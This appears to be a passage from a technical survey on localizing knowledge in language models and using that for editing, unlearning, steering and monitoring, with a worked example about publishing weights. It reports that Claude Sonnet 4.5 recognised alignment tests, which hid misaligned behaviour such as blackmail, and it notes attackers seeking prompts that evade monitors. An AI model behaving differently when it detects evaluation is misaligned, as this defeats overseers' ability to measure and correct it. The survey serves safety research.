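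Restoring layers in groups gave different results. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 0.78 of the loss, and adding layer 0's attention raised this to 0.94. Guo and colleagues found that this attention brings the wording of the relation into the subject's position, so the MLPs respond to the subject and that wording together. An edit based on one phrasing may therefore not work for another. When they fitted edits to many masked versions of a statement, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B, another diffusion model. They mainly compared ways of editing the traced block, so the gains show that covering more phrasings helps, but are not evidence that this block is a better place to edit than another.

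*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does compare editing sites. It adapted MEMIT to LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, wrote 500 facts in one batch, and varied both the token and the range of layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token, as tracing had suggested. They were still effective at the first subject token but much worse after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early to middle layers, which overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly. The experimenters therefore chose the layers by measuring edit success. Because these results are averages over many facts, they support tracing as a rough guide to the token and layer region, but they do not contradict the fact-by-fact result from GPT-J.

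In the same experiments, edits to the diffusion models worked when the new answer was a single token but deteriorated sharply as the answer grew longer, much more than in comparable models that write from left to right. This failure came from the optimisation rather than the location of the edits. The optimisation used only prompts in which the whole answer was masked, whereas a diffusion model fills in a long answer piece by piece. Including partly filled answers restored much of the lost performance.

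## Whether localization helps to remove knowledge

An edit meant to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris has succeeded once the model does so reliably. Removing a fact is harder, because a model can stop stating a fact that its weights still store. In the toy network that stores "Seattle" in layer 3, an edit in layer 12 would not remove the fact, since anyone who bypassed layer 12 or trained the change away would get "Seattle" back.

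The difference between erasing a stored fact and merely overriding it matters most for personal data and dangerous knowledge, which someone may try hard to extract. Because removal requires erasing the fact, localization could help with it even though Hase and colleagues found localization of little use for editing.

### Testing for knowledge that remains

Paraphrase tests check whether a model can still produce a fact when prompted in a form that the unlearning procedure did not use, such as different wording, another language or a multiple-choice question. If a model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" but reliably picks "Seattle" from four options, it still has the fact. These tests are easy to run, but they cover only the forms that the researcher thought of.

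In a relearning test, the researcher trains the model further and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. If the new training data contain the removed facts, the model will eventually learn them again even if nothing was left, so the researcher has to compare how quickly it learns them with how quickly a model that never knew them does. In another version, the researcher trains the model on half of the removed facts and tests it on the other half. If the model beats guessing on the second half, it must have kept some information about those facts. This works only if the facts are independent, because a model trained on half of a list of basketball players might answer "basketball" for the other half.

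If the knowledge returns in a well-controlled test, it was still in the weights. A test in which it doesn't return is weaker evidence that it was removed, because more training or a better attack might have brought it back.

Researchers can also check whether unlearning changed the relevant weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) does this in two open models for "concept vectors", parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attack.

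### Lookup and extraction as targets

In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, MLPs first enrich the subject's last token with associations, and attention later extracts the requested one. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, asked which of these stages unlearning should change. If it disrupts only extraction, "Seattle" remains in the residual stream, and the model may still extract it by another route when the question is in a different format. Changing the MLP lookup instead should keep "Seattle" out of the stream.

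Guo and colleagues identified the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a different procedure for each of two datasets. The first dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. For this dataset, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models.

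The answers in the second dataset, CounterFact, are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching instead. They first looked for heads and MLPs that act directly on the logits, which they called the extraction mechanism. They then looked for MLPs that influence the answer through that mechanism, which they treated as the lookup stage.

Guo and colleagues call methods "output tracing" if they rank components only by their effect on the answer. They tested two such methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, which is a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching. They expected both to rank extraction components above lookup components, because a few extraction components act directly on the logits and are used for many facts, while the lookup is spread over many MLPs.

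The evidence for this is good for attribution patching and mixed for causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected components containing 30% and 36%, respectively. These figures seem to be for Gemma-2-9B, judging by the layer sizes. Causal tracing did pick out some of the lookup layers in that model. In Gemma-7B, both methods favoured later MLPs.

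Training on outputs also seems to change extraction components more than lookup components when it can alter any part of the model. In one experiment, an optimiser could set roughly 6 million weights to zero anywhere in the model. It zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.1% of those in the lookup MLPs.

### How edits at the two sites held up

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components. They used a loss that rewarded a new answer or penalised the old one, while aiming to preserve other facts and performance on ordinary text. The sets of components chosen by lookup, by output tracing and at random had the same number of parameters. In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport after fine-tuning.

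| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

Training the components selected by attribution patching appeared to remove the fact completely when the model was tested on the original prompt, but the model still picked the right sport in three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs removed the fact in both formats. Training all components also did so, judged against the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among the four sports.

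The lookup site had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to assign 16 or 64 individual athletes to a wrong sport. In multiple-choice questions, models edited there gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. On CounterFact, lookup edits also transferred best to multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

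The relearning test involved retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports, while models edited at the lookup site recovered about 20%. The dataset has three sports, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and a score of 20% doesn't suggest that the knowledge returned.

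This test is stronger evidence that causal tracing chose a poor site than that the lookup site is special. Training all components, all MLPs or a random selection was competitive with training the lookup site. The gap also appeared on only one task. When the edit had reassigned every player of one sport to golf, all versions relearned the original facts completely, as expected when facts are not independent. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish them.

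Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited and tested them on the edited athletes. After edits at sites chosen by output tracing, the probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from some early layers. They were least able to identify it after lookup edits. This result is less independent than it looks, because the researchers had used similar probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and relearning results do not have this problem.

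### Unlearning when the location is known

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models store facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this uncertainty by training the knowledge into a location they chose. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, with a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The task was to make the models forget a tenth of the dataset.

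They worked with value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream. In a preliminary experiment, they selected 10% of the value vectors with each of three published localization methods and restricted unlearning to that selection. Random selections gave better results in both models. Either the methods had selected the wrong vectors, or selecting the right ones does not help. The main experiment separates these explanations:

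1. Fine-tune the whole model on the material it should keep. Perfect unlearning would later restore this model.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the material to be forgotten, with all other weights frozen.
3. Unlearn that material by updating either the same vectors (the "oracle" condition) or a different random 10% (the "random" condition).

The experiments used four unlearning methods. WGA and NPO lower the probability of the unwanted answers, DPO trains the model to prefer a reply like "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal states on the unwanted material towards a random direction.

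The main measure is based on extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only the first few words of an answer to complete the rest. Stronger unlearning usually also damages what the model should keep, so a comparison at a single strength can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and took the area under the curve, which is larger when the trade-off is better.

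| Method | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo2, random | OLMo2, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true location made no significant difference in any comparison, including those with a second measure (all p-values were above 0.3). Five random seeds per condition might be too few to reveal a small benefit, but the averages in the table differ by at most 0.007. A test with invented personal records gave a similar result, with 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors.

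Lee and colleagues considered whether the oracle had shown no benefit because all four methods train on the model's final outputs or internal states, without specifying what the value vectors should become. To test this, they trained each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs it had produced before the model learned the unwanted material. Updating the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on a fixed set of parameters.

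In their random condition, the vectors that had learned the unwanted material never changed, yet the model still scored as having forgotten it. The other vectors must have learned to counteract or divert what the original ones contribute. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so it is unknown how easily further training would undo this.

### Personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined a known location with a relearning test. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random, non-overlapping 5% of the model's weights. These sets excluded the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. The models were OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B (1 and 7 billion parameters).

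Training started from a pretrained model and used a mixture of ordinary text, text about the profiles, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text updated all weights. For text about a profile, the procedure updated only the 5% of weights assigned to that profile's group, by setting the gradient to zero for the rest. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the data reliably.

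Boglioni and colleagues measured whether unlearning changed the weights that had learned the unwanted data. They tested four kinds of information (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number), with three groups as the data to forget and three as the data to keep. They scored each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the set that learned the unwanted data scores higher than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

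The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1B model. "Answer remaining" is the share of the answer's tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Where it changes weights | Answer remaining | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | MLPs in layers 4 to 8 | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | Modules selected by their gradients | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | Anywhere | 17.7% | 0.515 |
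| OracleGrad | Only the weights that learned the data | 1.6% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT, and SimNPO is an ordinary unlearning method related to NPO. OracleGrad uses a simple algorithm that makes the unwanted answers less likely and the answers to keep more likely, but Boglioni and colleagues gave it the true location. SimNPO suppressed most of each email address, though its edits barely favored the right weights. Its localization score was at most 0.516 for any kind of data in either model.

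OracleGrad and SimNPO differed more in how much they reduced general ability when applied to the larger model. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. In the 1B model, both methods lowered the score by less than 3 points.

In the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose data they had memorised. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many profiles recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad left the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting erases knowledge that other methods only hide.

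The results for phone and licence numbers fit this explanation less well. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, although their localization scores were as far apart as before. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers even after unlearning with MemFlex, which had a localization score of 0.500. Either precise targeting is not always necessary, or the attack was too weak to reveal the knowledge that remained.

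OracleGrad's localization score is a product of the experiment's design, not a finding, because the method could change only weights in the right set. For example, the score would be 0.915 (0.83 plus half of the remaining 0.17) if the method changed 83% of the permitted weights and the score ranked weights by the size of the change. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also follow partly from the design. The right weights are scattered at random, so every large module contains about the same proportion of them, and choosing one module over another cannot raise the score. Natural training may group related knowledge in a way that such methods could find.

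OracleGrad and SimNPO differ both in their algorithm and in the information they use about the location, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of knowing the location. Running OracleGrad's algorithm on an equally large set of wrong weights would have been a cleaner control, as Lee and colleagues did with their own algorithm. The experiment also does not show how well causal tracing would find the right weights, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing and took AlphaEdit's choice of layers from earlier work.

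### Suppressing an answer and removing it

These studies, which seem to disagree about whether localization helps unlearning, measured different outcomes. When the outcome is the model's output on the usual prompt, finding the right location seems unnecessary. Lee and colleagues got the same trade-off from the wrong weights as from the right ones, SimNPO suppressed email addresses even though its localization score was near chance, and most of Guo and colleagues' edits worked on the original prompt regardless of where they were made.

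Location had more effect on how well the removal lasted. Edits at the lookup layers held up better under multiple-choice questions and relearning than edits at sites chosen by output tracing, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses. This fits the difference between hiding a fact and erasing it, since an optimiser can suppress an answer at any point between the stored fact and the output, but must change the storage to remove the fact.

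There is still little evidence that localization helps remove knowledge durably. The evidence is one relearning result on athletes, where training the whole model did about as well, and one on email addresses, where the algorithms differed. Training the whole model also changes the lookup layers, so durable removal may depend on changing the layers that store the knowledge, even if nobody knows which layers those are. A direct test would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong weights and then try to make the model relearn the material.

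### Choosing the location before training

A developer can decide in advance where a model will learn dangerous knowledge, rather than search for it after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Routing* (2024), partly because finding the right part of a trained network had proved difficult. Models could also relearn very quickly a concept that earlier researchers had pruned from them.

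Training computes a gradient for every weight by working backwards from the error through the network. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a factor α that depends on the training example:

gradient at v = sum over the later nodes u that v feeds into of α × (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Where α is 0, the example cannot change the weights behind that connection, although the model still uses them to make its prediction. A developer can therefore choose which part of the network learns from selected text and delete that part after training.

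Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers and routed selected tokens from those stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

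Cloud and colleagues argue for routing over filtering out unwanted text because labels are incomplete, and routing some examples also draws related knowledge to the same place, which they call absorption. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and tokens such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that dimension too. When only part of the unwanted text had labels, routing removed the knowledge better than filtering out the labelled part. They also applied routing to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

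Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and treat each piece of text according to its label:

| Text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Reserved only |
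| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | All others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

The procedure in the second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero after training does little other damage.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it into the training data. Leakage fell as they increased model size from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated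 the reserved weights, probably because those weights already processed Spanish.

A more realistic experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled whole articles, so biology also appeared in articles with other labels. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended.

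They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Removal method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking resisted relearning about as well as keeping the text out of training, and seven times as well as RMU. Poorer general performance could also slow relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose performance on general text they had matched to the masked model's by training them for less time. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model.

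The method reduces general performance. On Wikipedia, it needs about 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general text. In the bilingual experiment with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data had been after 80% of its training.

The models in these experiments are far smaller than those that might help someone build a weapon. Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predict text because the models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities. They expect that, as with filtering, a user could restore some of the missing ability by putting the information in the prompt.

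These results show that ablation can durably remove knowledge that training has confined to known weights. However, the developer has to choose which knowledge to confine before training, so the method cannot be applied to an existing model. Ordinary training does not control where knowledge is stored, so the knowledge to be removed may share weights with knowledge the developer wants to keep.

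## When a safety intervention should rely on localization

A developer who did not confine dangerous knowledge before training has to rely on the locations that later experiments suggest. Whether those locations are reliable enough depends on the planned use. Evidence that justifies steering a model may be much too weak to support a public claim that the model no longer knows something.

### What each intervention needs

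| Intervention | Claim it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the model as it runs | Changing the component reliably changes the output as intended | The effect disappears or reverses on new kinds of prompt |
| Monitoring the component | The model uses the component in all the cases that matter | The behaviour occurs while the component looks normal |
| Editing weights | Changing this site changes the target and spares the rest | Related facts or skills suffer |
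| Claiming removal | No other route to the knowledge remains | The knowledge returns under new prompts or further training |

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the activations. It can work through a direction that the model never normally uses, because the goal is only to change the output. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a vector may mix several concepts. They want evidence that its effect carries over to other kinds of prompt and combines predictably with other interventions before anyone says that the model "represents" a concept such as honesty along it.

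A monitor reads a component and raises an alarm when its activation looks suspicious. This works as long as the activation stays correlated with the misbehaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which a probe could identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, yet removing that information hardly affected BERT's word predictions. A grammar tool could still use such a probe. Correlation is less reliable for a safety monitor, because attackers will look for prompts on which the model misbehaves without the component. The team building the monitor therefore has to ablate the component on both ordinary and attack prompts and check that the behaviour depends on it in both cases.

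How precisely a team must know what an activation means depends on the intervention. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes/no classifier can tolerate any linear remixing of the coordinates, since a straight boundary stays straight. They suggest that steering requires knowing which group of directions belongs to the concept, and that knowledge editing requires knowing the individual directions. The requirement for editing seems too strict if the edit only has to change an answer, because ROME did that at nearly every layer of GPT-J without such knowledge. It makes more sense if the edit must also leave other facts unchanged. Joshi and colleagues also point out that model edits do not combine reliably, so a team that has tested edits one at a time still has to test them together.

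A claim of removal is the hardest to support, because it covers every possible route to the knowledge, including routes nobody has tried.

### What three kinds of evidence about refusal permit

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three rungs of causal claims with an example about refusal. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably can also use this example as a guide.

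If a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the developer can conclude only that refusal is decodable there. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. If most of the refused prompts in the data mention weapons, the probe may only detect talk of weapons. It would then flag history homework that mentions weapons and miss harmful requests on other subjects. Successful decoding therefore justifies only a trial of the probe as a monitor on new prompts.

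To justify steering, a developer needs evidence that changing the activations makes the model refuse harmful requests more often under the tested conditions. New attacks still require separate tests, and so do harmless requests, because an intervention that made the model refuse everything would also increase refusals of harmful requests.

Per-prompt evidence is most useful after an incident. If an attacker gets the model to comply with a particular request, the developer can look for a change in activations that would have made it refuse. Finding one shows how that failure could have been prevented. But with thousands of activations to adjust, a developer can probably find such a change for almost any prompt. The change is useful for defence only if it also works on attacks that weren't used to find it.

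### Measured success and stated assumptions

Many researchers doubt that safety work has to wait for a full causal account. The best-known statement of this position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because self-repair prevents causal interventions from giving clean information. It now judges methods by how well they do on a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards a real safety goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

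The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a vector associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%, although they understood little of the underlying mechanism. Sparse autoencoders, a much more complex tool for finding meaningful directions, did no better.

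Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite edits that revert on paraphrases and probes that fail on new kinds of data as evidence that local success often does not last. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, so that an observer without a magnet cannot tell which one is magnetised. Similarly, a researcher cannot separate sentiment from topic in a model if the two always vary together in the test data.

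The Sonnet 4.5 audit depended on an assumption of this kind. The 8% figure reflects how the model would behave outside tests only if the vector suppressed test recognition without directly causing misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty, and reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it engage in blackmail, one of the behaviours at issue. The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. This is close to the objection Joshi and colleagues raise.

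Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to write such assumptions down. An identification assumption is a condition under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. For activation patching they list three:

- The chosen components include every causal pathway.
- Patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
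- The measure captures the behaviour of interest.

Under this proposal, a paper with a causal claim would list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each assumption, the paper would report a test, show how a violation would change the results, or describe a finding that would count against the assumption.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen to include influential and recent work. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. Only one person coded these papers. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

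The second zero means little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell which sections a paper contained. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is in the field.

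The lack of a section on a problem is also only a rough sign that a paper didn't discuss it. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues' IOI paper for not engaging with the possibility that an intervention activates parallel circuits, but the paper reported backup name movers, which become active in this way. A numbered list of assumptions would have made the failed one easier to notice.

Measured success on varied, realistic prompts seems a reasonable standard for steering, since failures show up in the output and the team can switch the intervention off. Requiring the team to identify a unique mechanism would delay useful tools for little benefit. For removal, the untested routes matter most, so a team that claims removal should say which routes it assumes are closed. Others will then know what to attack.

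### Removing a capability by ablating five heads

Some interventions appear at first to remove a capability. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced mathematical ability in six Llama and Qwen models by zeroing five attention heads in each. The same method had more variable effects on writing code, swearing and rhyming.

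Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B singly would take 1,024 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead switched off random groups of heads and fitted the equation

accuracy = baseline + (sum of the effects of the heads switched off) + error

with a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero. For mathematics in this model, they used 100 groups, each with about 2% of the heads, so each head was off in roughly two evaluations. They used 100 word problems from the benchmark GSM8K for this search and tested the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects on full datasets.

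| Ablation in Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (points) | Arithmetic (points) | General benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five selected heads, set to their mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, set to zero | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

These controls show that the loss is far greater than from ablating five arbitrary heads, does not depend on using zero as the replacement, and extends to a dataset not used in the search. The general benchmarks show little collateral damage, but they are all multiple choice, while the coding tests require whole programs. For the coding heads, another task with long written answers would be a better control, since an ablation might damage long answers of any kind.

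Bair and colleagues call the heads "necessary, but not sufficient". They are insufficient because the model did poorly when it kept these heads and lost most of the others. But "necessary" is too strong, at least for mathematics. Without these heads, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 37.8%, so it still solved more than a third of the problems. The heads are necessary for its normal performance when the rest of the model is unchanged.

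Two of the five heads account for about 35 points of the loss. Earlier research found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Ablating these heads may therefore keep the numbers from reaching the components that add them, while leaving those components intact. The search also treats interactions between heads as noise, so it could easily miss the kind of dormant backups that conditional co-ablation can reveal.

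The results on hazardous knowledge are more directly relevant to safety. Bair and colleagues applied the method to WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five heads lowered the biology score only from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the chemistry and cybersecurity scores by about 3 points each. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating a single head lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

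The ablation that lowered the WMDP score also lowered the score on MMLU, which has the same format, from 60.4% to 23.7%. It barely hurt performance on word problems and ordinary text completion. Bair and colleagues conclude that the model uses the head for knowledge questions with multiple-choice answers. The model may still have known the biology and lost the ability to pick an option, so the drop on WMDP alone does not show that the ablation removed the knowledge.

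The paper does not present its method as unlearning and reports no relearning test. Its results support the claim that a few heads make a large and fairly specific contribution to some skills, which could help a team choose where to steer, but they do not show that the method removes those skills.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to publish the weights of a 32-layer model that has learned 200 hazardous facts, and causal tracing shows large effects in MLP layers 6 to 10. The team has to decide whether to edit those layers. Anyone can fine-tune published weights, which could bring back suppressed answers, so the team needs to remove the facts. If the model stayed behind an interface that did not allow fine-tuning, reliably suppressing the answers might be enough.

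Researchers already edit models where tracing shows the largest effects. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) selected layers for unlearning this way, using 1,000 prompts from the original causal tracing study. But tracing may not distinguish hazardous facts from any others. *Behemoth* (2026) used 120,000 synthetic facts and found that patching results were similar for every kind of relation, with no sign that the model divided the facts among its layers. The team therefore treats layers 6 to 10 as a hypothesis. It could also check its localization method on a model where the true location is known, such as those Boglioni and colleagues trained.

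The original tracing added noise to the subject, and restoring the five MLPs recovered 60% of the lost probability. As a second baseline, the team now replaces the subject with a harmless one of the same type. Recovery still peaks in the same layers, but at 25%, so the site remains a candidate. If the peak had disappeared, those layers might only have helped the model recognise the type of subject. The model also has to do that to recall harmless facts, so the team would have looked elsewhere.

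The second baseline was a denoising experiment, which showed that the site can restore part of the answer. The team also tests the other patching direction, noising, by copying the five MLP outputs from the harmless prompt into the clean run. The probability of the hazardous answer falls only from 80% to 70%, which suggests that the model has another route to the answer. A large effect in both directions would have pointed to a bottleneck, which would be a good place to steer or monitor. If only noising had a large effect, as with an AND gate, editing the site might have blocked the answer without erasing the fact.

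**Joint ablation.** The team looks for the other route by corrupting the site together with other groups of layers. Corrupting early attention alone lowers the probability from 80% to 74%, but corrupting it together with the MLPs lowers it to 21%. In log-odds, which suit such comparisons better than probability, the loss is 0.3 for early attention alone, 0.5 for the MLPs alone, and 2.7 for both together. The two groups apparently compensate for each other, so the team adds early attention to the site. If the joint loss had been close to the sum of the separate losses, the team would have kept the original site.

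So far the team has changed only activations. *TULIP* (2026) explains that even a successful patch can mislead, because the model that receives it usually knows the fact already and its later layers may supply the answer themselves. When *TULIP* patched states into a model that had never learned the fact, beyond a certain layer this model could read out the answer equally well. Those later layers do a general job that unlearning should preserve. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) also distinguishes causal involvement from editable storage, and supplements tracing with tests on weights, including transplants.

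The team edits the traced site and, for comparison, 20 random sets of weights of the same size. Every edit uses the same training method and computing budget. To make the edits equally strong, each continues until the model gives the hazardous answer to only 2% of the training prompts. If tracing were no better than random choice, the traced site would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of sparing harmless facts better than all 20 random sites. Here it ranks eighth of the 21, so tracing did not help find a more selective edit. The team still keeps the traced site in the comparison because an edit there may be more durable. It also edits the whole model in a separate copy, since localization is useful only if it works better than that simpler option.

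| Weights edited | Hazardous answers on training prompts | On unseen prompts | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced site | 2% | 5% | 38% |
| Random sites (median) | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Whole model | 2% | 6% | 35% |
| None, in a model that never learned the facts | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The unseen prompts include paraphrases, other languages, and questions that require reasoning from a fact. *TULIP* found that the layer at which later readout can take over varies widely between inputs, so a site chosen from averages may fail on some of them. The team also asks harmless multiple-choice questions. If those scores had collapsed as well, the team would have rejected the edit for damaging the format, as in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the traced site works much better than editing random ones, but some prompts still leak. Even if none of 300 independent prompts leaked, the team could only conclude with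 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1% on prompts of the same kind, and attackers would choose other kinds.

To test for relearning, the team fine-tunes each model on half of the facts and tests it on the other half. The model in the last row of the table is the control. If the team has no such model, it can estimate this baseline with invented facts. To check that this fine-tuning attack is strong enough, the team also needs a copy in which it has hidden the knowledge without removing it. The models with random-site edits work as that copy here, since their median recovery is 61%.

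After the edit at the traced site, 38% of the answers return, compared with 4% in the model that never learned the facts. Much of the knowledge is still in the weights, so this edit does not justify publishing them. The team also has no reason to prefer the traced site, because editing the whole model worked about as well. It could offer the model only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning and use either edit as one safeguard among several, or train a new model without the hazardous material.

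If relearning had recovered only about 4% after edits at the traced site but still 61% after edits at the random sites, the team would have had good evidence for editing the traced site, regardless of the patching results. It could have reported that the knowledge did not return under attacks of that strength and listed the attacks it had not tried.
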